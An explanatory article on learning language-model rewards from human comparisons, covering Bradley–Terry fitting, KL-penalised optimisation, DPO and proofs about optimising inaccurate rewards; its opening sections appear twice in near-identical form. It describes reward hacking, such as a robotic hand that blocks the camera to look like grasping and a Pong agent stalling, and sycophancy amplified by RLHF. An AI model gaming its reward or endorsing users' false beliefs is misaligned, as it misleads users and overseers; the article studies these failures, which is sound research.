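# Learning rewards for language models from human preferences: the problems of inaccurate rewards, disagreeing raters and multimodal inputs

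## How a language model's reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers of language models apply it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next word of text, mostly from the internet. A model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer questions helpfully. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can read two answers and say which they prefer. RLHF uses many thousands of these choices to learn a numerical score for answers, called the reward, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

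The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. Raters are the people who compare answers. The reward model is a second model, fitted to the raters' choices, that assigns a score r(x,y) to any answer. The true reward is the quality that the developers want answers to have. Nobody observes it directly, and most of the method's problems come from differences between it and the reward model's score.

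### Origins

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks, training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The team asked for comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so asking people to reward every action would have taken far too much human time. Instead, the researchers fitted a network to the choices and used its output as the reward. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, for which a reward seems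 hard to write by hand, from 900 comparisons that took under an hour.

Groups led by Ziegler in 2019 and Stiennon in 2020 then applied the method to language models, training them to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. OpenAI extended it to the full range of requests its customers submitted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT, in detail. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as systems that depended on the method.

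### The procedure

InstructGPT remains the usual example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, presents InstructGPT's stages as the standard pipeline.

The OpenAI team began with GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations of the answers they would want to see. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, using ordinary supervised learning, and the resulting model followed instructions passably. This model also serves later as the reference policy, π_ref, which the final policy must stay close to.

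For each of 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model was itself a language model, with 6 billion parameters, whose last layer the team had replaced so that it output a single number instead of predicting the next word. Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by always processing the comparisons from one prompt together.

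In the last stage, the policy wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps, made high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, refit the reward model and repeat the process. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from the supervised models, and only some used answers from policies already trained with PPO.

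Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked it about as much, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of particular raters. But the evaluation relied on the same kind of judgement that the training optimised, so these results can show only that the method produces answers such raters approve of.

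### From comparisons to scores

To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the chance that a rater picks answer y_w over answer y_l depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

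Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices which raters actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison, with y_w now the answer the rater picked, the loss is

−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ),

and training lowers its average over the dataset. If the reward model already puts the winner ahead by 1, the comparison costs 0.31. If it puts the winner behind by 1, the cost is 1.31, and the parameters move accordingly. When the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, as Liu and colleagues point out, this is just logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features.

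The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the comparisons can determine only those differences. Adding 5 to every score leaves each predicted win rate unchanged. So does adding a different constant for each prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

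Comparisons alone also can't determine the size of the score differences. Raters vary in how reliably they pick the answer they value more. Adding this reliability to the formula as a choice sharpness β gives σ( β·(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) ). Doubling β while halving all the scores changes no probability, so comparisons determine only the product of β and the score difference. A 55% win rate may come from attentive raters who see almost no difference between two answers, or from inattentive raters comparing answers that differ greatly in value to them.

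The Bradley–Terry model also implies that raters' mistakes vanish as the gap in reward between two answers grows, but people still make some mistakes when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater chooses at random, whatever the gap. This limits the predicted chance that a rater picks the better answer to 95%.

### From scores to a policy

The obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest possible average score. Early attempts at this went badly: language models trained without any restraint often drifted into nonsense that the reward model happened to score well, as Casper and colleagues report. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy and maximise

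E[ r(x,y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation of the reward.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/λ ) / Z(x),

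where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt x add up to 1. Solving for r and putting the result back into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into λ·log Z(x) − λ·KL( π ‖ π_opt ). Nothing in the first term depends on π, and the second is never positive, so the best policy is the one that makes the divergence zero, namely π_opt itself. PPO only approximates it in practice.

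In the formula, a smaller λ makes the optimal policy favour higher-scoring answers more strongly. Take two answers that the reference policy finds equally likely, one scoring 1 higher than the other. At λ = 1 the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7 to 1, and at λ = 0.1 by about 22,000 to 1. If the reward model was wrong about that difference, the policy at λ = 0.1 will still almost always choose the higher-scoring answer over the other. Overoptimisation occurs when training has gone so far that the true reward falls while the learned reward still rises. The reward's missing zero point does not affect the optimal policy, because Z(x) cancels any constant added to every score. The reward's scale does matter, because the policy depends on r/λ, and as shown above, the comparisons alone do not determine the scale.

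One can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It is simple and works with almost any model, but a larger N again means stronger optimisation. Drawing more answers raises the chance of finding an excellent one but also, as Liu and colleagues warn, of finding one that the reward model overrates.

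Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the separate reward model instead. It reads the closed-form solution backwards. If π is the optimal policy for some reward, then that reward must be λ·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) plus λ·log Z(x), and the awkward Z(x) cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

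−log σ( λ·[ log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] ).

Training now raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference policy, without reinforcement learning. (Papers on DPO usually write β for λ.) This is much simpler, but the method still assumes that a single score per answer, passed through the logistic function, explains what raters choose, so it shares any flaws in that assumption.

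### Rewards from other sources

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers have found substitutes. With AI feedback, a capable language model replaces the human rater and picks the better of two answers, often according to written principles. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a program against its unit tests or comparing an arithmetic answer with the known result. It is available only for tasks that have such a check, and it does not measure tone or tact. Some reward models, often called generative, write out a judgement of the answer before giving a score or verdict. AI feedback and generative reward models both still rely on a learned judge, which has its own biases.

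### The problems as the surveys put them

Casper and colleagues sort the difficulties of RLHF into those of the human feedback, those of the reward model and those of the policy, with a short addition on training the reward model and the policy together. They call a difficulty tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Their list has 13 tractable and 10 fundamental entries. The reward model has the largest share of fundamental entries, with four out of five: a reward function represents even one person's values poorly, a single one cannot represent a diverse society, a reward model can generalise badly from perfectly correct labels, and optimising an imperfect reward leads to high scores without the quality they should indicate (reward hacking). In an appendix, however, they call two of these four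 marginal cases and concede that representing a diverse society is a problem for AI alignment in general. The classification is based on informed judgement, and researchers have since studied some of its entries through proofs and experiments.

A later survey by Liu and colleagues attributes the gap between the learned reward and what people want to where the reward model's errors lie. The model may be accurate on average over the answers that raters saw, but optimisation moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, including those that score highly by mistake. It also moves the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the comparisons or absent from them. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the easiest thing to measure, therefore does not guarantee a good policy.

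A second problem is that one reward has to represent many people who disagree. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three major projects, some between raters and some between raters and researchers. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split these raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The small drop suggests that the models generalize well among contractors who passed the same screening test, but I would not assume the same for the general public. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

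## How a language model's reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers of language models apply it after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of text, most of it from the internet. A model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer questions helpfully. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can read two answers and say which they prefer. RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a numerical score, called the reward, and then adjusts the model so that its answers score highly.

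The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. Raters are the people who compare answers. The reward model is a second model, fitted to the raters' choices, that gives any answer a score r(x,y). The true reward is the quality the developers want answers to have. Nobody observes it directly, and most of the method's problems arise because the reward model's score differs from it.

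### Origins

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems, before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. A person watched two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than they gave absolute scores. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so asking people to reward every action would have taken too much of their time. Instead, the researchers fitted a network to the choices and used its output as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips,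 a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand, from 900 comparisons that took under an hour to collect.

Groups led by Ziegler in 2019 and Stiennon in 2020 then applied the method to language models, training them to continue a text in a given style and to write summaries. OpenAI extended it to the whole range of requests that its customers typed in. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT, in detail. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as systems that depended on the method.

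### The procedure

InstructGPT is still the usual worked example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, presents InstructGPT's stages as the standard pipeline.

The OpenAI team started with GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, the answers they would want to see. Supervised training on about 13,000 prompts with such answers produced a model that already followed instructions better than GPT-3. This model later serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which the final policy must stay close to.

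Next, for each of 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by always processing the comparisons from one prompt together. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had altered to output one number instead of a next word.

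In the last stage, the policy wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, made high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the new policy, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models, with only some from policies already trained with PPO.

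Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT's answers about as much, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of particular raters. But the evaluation relied on the same kind of judgement that the training optimised, so it can show only that the method produces answers such raters approve of.

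### From comparisons to scores

To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the chance that a rater picks answer y_w over answer y_l depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

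Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices which raters actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison, with y_w now the answer the rater picked, the loss is

−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ),

and training lowers its average over the dataset. If the reward model already puts the winner ahead by 1, the comparison costs 0.31. If it puts the winner behind by 1, the cost is 1.31, and the parameters move accordingly. When the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, as Liu and colleagues point out, this is just logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features.

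The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the data can determine only those differences. Adding 5 to every score leaves each predicted win rate unchanged. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

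Comparisons alone also don't determine how large the reward differences are. Raters vary in how reliably they pick the answer they value more, and the formula can include this reliability as a choice sharpness β, giving σ( β·(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) ). Doubling β while halving all the scores changes no probability, so comparisons reveal only the product of β and the score difference. A 55% win rate may come from attentive raters who value the two answers almost equally, or from inattentive raters who value one much more.

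The Bradley–Terry model also implies that raters' mistakes vanish as the gap in reward between two answers grows, but people sometimes choose wrongly even when the gap is large. To correct for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater chooses at random, whatever the gap, which caps any answer's predicted win rate at 95%.

### From scores to a policy

The obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest possible average score. Without some restraint this goes badly: language models often drift into nonsensical text, as Casper and colleagues report from the early work. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy and maximise

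E[ r(x,y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The weight λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/λ ) / Z(x),

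where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt x add up to 1. Solving for r and putting the result back into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into λ·log Z(x) − λ·KL( π ‖ π_opt ). The term with Z(x) does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the one that makes the divergence zero, namely π_opt itself. PPO only approximates it in practice.

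In this formula, the optimal policy depends strongly on λ. If the reference policy finds two answers equally likely and one scores 1 higher than the other, the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring answer by about 2.7 to 1 at λ = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 at λ = 0.1. If the reward model was wrong about that difference, the policy at λ = 0.1 follows the error almost every time it gives one of these two answers. Researchers call it overoptimisation when training goes so far that the true reward falls while the learned one still rises. The reward's missing zero point doesn't affect the optimal policy, because Z(x) cancels any constant added to every score. The scale does affect it, since the solution depends on the ratio r/λ, and the comparisons alone do not determine the scale.

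One can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It is simple and works with almost any model, but a larger N again means stronger optimisation. Drawing more answers raises the chance of finding an excellent one and also, as Liu and colleagues warn, of finding one that the reward model overrates.

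Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the separate reward model instead. It reads the closed-form solution backwards. If π is the optimal policy for some reward, then that reward must be λ·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) plus λ·log Z(x), and the awkward Z(x) cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

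−log σ( λ·[ log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] ).

Training now raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference policy, without reinforcement learning. (Papers on DPO usually write β for λ.) This makes training much simpler, but the method still assumes that a single score per answer, passed through the logistic function, explains what raters choose, so any flaws in that assumption still affect the result.

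### Rewards from other sources

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers have found substitutes. With AI feedback, a capable language model picks the better of two answers instead of a human rater, sometimes according to written principles. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a program against its unit tests or comparing a sum with the known result. It is available only for tasks that can be checked this way, and it does not measure tone or tact. Some reward models, often called generative, write a judgement of the answer before giving a score or a verdict.

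### The problems as the surveys put them

Casper and colleagues sorted the difficulties of RLHF into those of the human feedback, the reward model and the policy, with a short addition on training the reward model and the policy together. They called a difficulty tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Counting their entries gives 13 tractable and 10 fundamental. The reward model has the highest share of fundamental difficulties, at four out of five: a reward function represents even one person's values poorly, a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels, and optimising an imperfect reward leads to high scores without the quality they should indicate (reward hacking). However, in an appendix they describe two of these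 four as marginal cases, and they concede that representing a diverse society is a problem for AI alignment in general.

Liu and colleagues trace the mismatch between the learned reward and what people want to where the reward model makes errors. A reward model may be accurate on average over the answers that raters saw, but optimisation moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, including those that score highly by mistake. It also moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the comparisons or absent from them. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is comparatively easy to measure, therefore does not guarantee a good policy.

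A single reward also has to represent many people who disagree. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three major projects. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split these raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. The small drop suggests that the models generalize to other contractors who passed the same screening test, but it is weak evidence about anyone else. The usual loss treats the remaining disagreement as noise, so the majority tends to win where preferences really differ. Liu and colleagues ask whether the reward model should estimate the average person's preferences, those of a subgroup, those of each individual, or some compromise that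 treats no group too badly, a question that more data will not answer.

The remaining problem is how to handle images, video and sound. *RLHF* (Sharma, Mehta and Raina, 2025) criticizes most surveys for concentrating on text, and the other two surveys do state that language models are their main concern. Sharma and colleagues argue that models that take in video fail in ways that text-only training cannot fix, such as describing things the video does not show. A reward model that reads only the words cannot tell an accurate description of a video from an invented one. Sharma and colleagues also argue that most training setups encode the norms of a majority culture, and that the resulting models misread instructions from people outside it.

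### Where a misspecified reward comes from

A learned reward is misspecified when it ranks answers differently from the true reward. The error can come from a wrong model of how raters choose between answers, from too little or too narrow data, or from mistaken judgements by the raters, and the remedy depends on the source.

A model of choice is wrong when its formula linking scores to choices does not describe how the raters chose. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its value. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit scores A about 0.4 higher than B, although the raters' own valuations of B average 4. The comparisons would look the same if nobody overlooked anything and 40% of people prized B while the rest had no use for it. Collecting more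 comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

A reward model trained on too little or too narrow data can still go wrong on answers unlike those it has seen, even if the choice model is right and every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues showed this on the video game Pong by taking all their comparisons from the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The labels came from the game's own score, so rater error was not the cause. The choice model was not the cause either, because the same method with comparisons spread over the whole of training came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the real score. Fresh data helps with this problem if it comes from the current policy, but it cannot remove the problem altogether,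 since a finite sample never covers every possible answer.

Mistaken raters are the hardest of these to detect. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained by raters who saw a three-dimensional scene only as a flat image. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. They also cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Sometimes the fault is in what raters are asked to judge. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when collecting InstructGPT's training data, even for potentially harmful requests, but for the final evaluation they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". When raters make the same mistake consistently, collecting more labels from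 them makes the reward model reproduce it more exactly. Testing the model on comparisons held back from training will not expose the mistake either, because they contain it too.

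## Proofs about optimising an inaccurate reward

A reward model's errors do little harm until a developer optimises a policy against the model. The amount of harm then depends on the kind of error, and researchers have proved results for several kinds.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Researchers call a reward that stands in for the true one a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when raising a policy's proxy reward can lower its true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy π′ has a higher average proxy reward than another policy π but a lower average true reward. Otherwise, the two rewards are unhackable.

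Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the two rooms more, so the proxy is hackable.

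This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, whereas a language model gives each answer a probability. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all such stochastic policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must either be constant, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. For a single prompt, this follows because a policy's average reward is the sum of the answers' scores weighted by their probabilities, so it changes linearly as probability moves between answers. Unless a non-constant proxy's scores are a positive multiple of the true ones plus a constant, some shift of probability raises the proxy average and lowers the true average. A small shift of this kind is possible from any policy that gives every answer some probability.

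Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can fail this test. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 on both measures. A policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst one 60% of the time averages 1.2 on the proxy but 0.8 on the true reward.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

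Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts any pair of policies, including harmless pairs and those that training is unlikely to visit. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might pass over a policy that solves climate change, but that would not be a fault in the proxy. A hackable proxy therefore need not lead to hacking. However, the theorem does rule out a learned reward that is safe to optimise by any route and to any degree, unless it matches the true reward up to scale and a constant. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating reward learning as a way to find a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment.

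*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical standard. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and calls the proxy hackable only if its optimal policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The three-answer proxy above is not hackable by this definition, because its optimal policy always gives the best answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that the repaired reward it constructs is not hackable. This guarantees only that the optimal policy for the repaired reward has at least as high a true reward as the reference policy.

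### What the reward leaves out

Some proxies are wrong because they ignore things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes and limited resources, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A person's utility increases with every attribute, but the agent's proxy depends on only some of them.

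If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower a missing attribute a little further to raise one that the proxy rewards. This alone does not prove that the person is worse off, since the gain might outweigh the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two further conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, roughly, when each attribute has diminishing returns or becomes harder to increase as it grows. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

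They illustrate this with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimising the proxy sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total utility of 14.1. The floor at zero limits the loss in this example, and the theorem's unlimited losses require a much lower floor.

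A reward model could omit an attribute in this way if raters cannot perceive it, such as the accuracy of a claim they cannot check. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that the agent optimises the proxy completely, which a KL penalty is meant to prevent. They also prove that two changes help. One is to hold the missing attributes at their current values, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The other is to update the proxy regularly, so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the margin. Small steps then improve true utility, provided the agent doesn't waste resources. This supports collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, although the proof assumes that the person knows which attributes matter most, whereas a reward model has to infer them.

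A proxy can also reward too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a task in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to a goal worth M, then spends a very long time elsewhere before it can try again. If the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20, the agent maximises the proxy by staying there forever, collecting M/20 at every step. The theorem covers one specially built example, so it shows that a small error can be disastrous in a task with many steps, but not how often this happens.

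### Very large errors on rare answers

Developers use a KL penalty because they expect a reward model to be fairly accurate near the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine whether staying close to that policy is enough. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the reference policy's answers have very large errors. The error is heavy-tailed if the share of these answers with an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t as t grows.

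With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. If F(t) is the share of reference answers with an error above t, and the policy raises the total probability of these answers to p, the average learned reward rises by roughly p·t or more, while the divergence is at most about p·log(p/F(t)). Setting p = 10/t therefore gives a gain of roughly 10 or more. If F(t) = 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.16 at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. As t grows, the policy gives these overrated answers less often, but they are overrated by more. If instead F(t) shrinks like e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 10 however large t becomes, so the KL penalty still discourages this strategy.

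Because such a policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, it barely improves the true reward, as long as the true reward is not heavy-tailed. No positive value of λ prevents this. The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They also point out that bounding the reward removes the problem, but may introduce a new error where real stakes are unbounded, as in stock trading.

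If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as λ approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the paper, the reward model makes random errors on answers of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that were overrated by chance, so selecting ever higher scores drives the average quality back to the middle.

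Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 answers written by a chat model. The scores of the chat model's answers looked approximately normal, hence light-tailed, while the larger reward model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring sequences but found none that a policy could exploit without a large increase in divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 units of divergence and raise the reward by less than 0.03. This is only weak evidence about other reward models, since no search can cover more than a tiny part of all possible texts. But if the errors are light-tailed, the overoptimisation measured in experiments needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true quality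 are not independent.

### Low error on the training data

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) compares this error with regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. For a given data distribution, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model with that error leads to a policy with high regret, and a KL penalty does not generally prevent this.

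Rare answers can also cause this problem without heavy tails. Suppose that one reference answer in 10,000 is harmful and has a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it at 10. All other answers have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The average error is only 0.0011, which would look excellent in any test. At λ = 1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each harmful answer, relative to the others, by e^10, or about 22,000. Harmful answers then make up 69% of the policy's output.

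Whether an average error is low enough depends on the rarest answers that matter. If an answer has probability q in the data, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/q on that answer. For long texts, q is extremely small, so the guarantee has little practical value unless the reward model generalises well to answers it has hardly seen. The average error does not measure this kind of generalisation.

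### How optimisation changes a behaviour

These results concern the true reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) instead predicts how often a trained policy shows a particular behaviour. They apply this to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

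Their main result follows directly from the formula for the optimal policy. Fix a prompt and let g(y) measure a behaviour in answer y, for example 1 if the answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. Write w(y) = exp( r(y)/λ ) for the factor by which optimisation reweights an answer. The constant Z is then the average of w under the reference policy, and

E_opt[g] = E_ref[g·w] / Z.

Subtracting the behaviour's average under the reference policy gives

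E_opt[g] − E_ref[g] = ( E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g]·E_ref[w] ) / Z = Cov_ref( g, w ) / Z.

So the change in any bounded behaviour equals its covariance with the exponentiated reward under the reference policy, divided by Z. Optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it tend to have a larger exponentiated reward.

For example, suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers endorse a user's false belief and score 1, while the rest score 0. At λ = 1, an endorsing answer has weight e, about 2.72, and any other answer has weight 1. Then Z = 0.2·2.72 + 0.8 ≈ 1.34 and the covariance is about 0.275, so the share of endorsing answers rises by 0.275/1.34 ≈ 0.20, from 20% to about 40%. With the same reward model at λ = 0.5, the weight of an endorsing answer is e², about 7.39, and the share rises to about 65%.

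When a behaviour is either present or absent, the change also equals s(1−s)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where s is the share of reference answers that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. If the reference policy almost never endorses a false belief, s(1−s) is close to zero, so moderate optimisation can make that endorsement only slightly more common.

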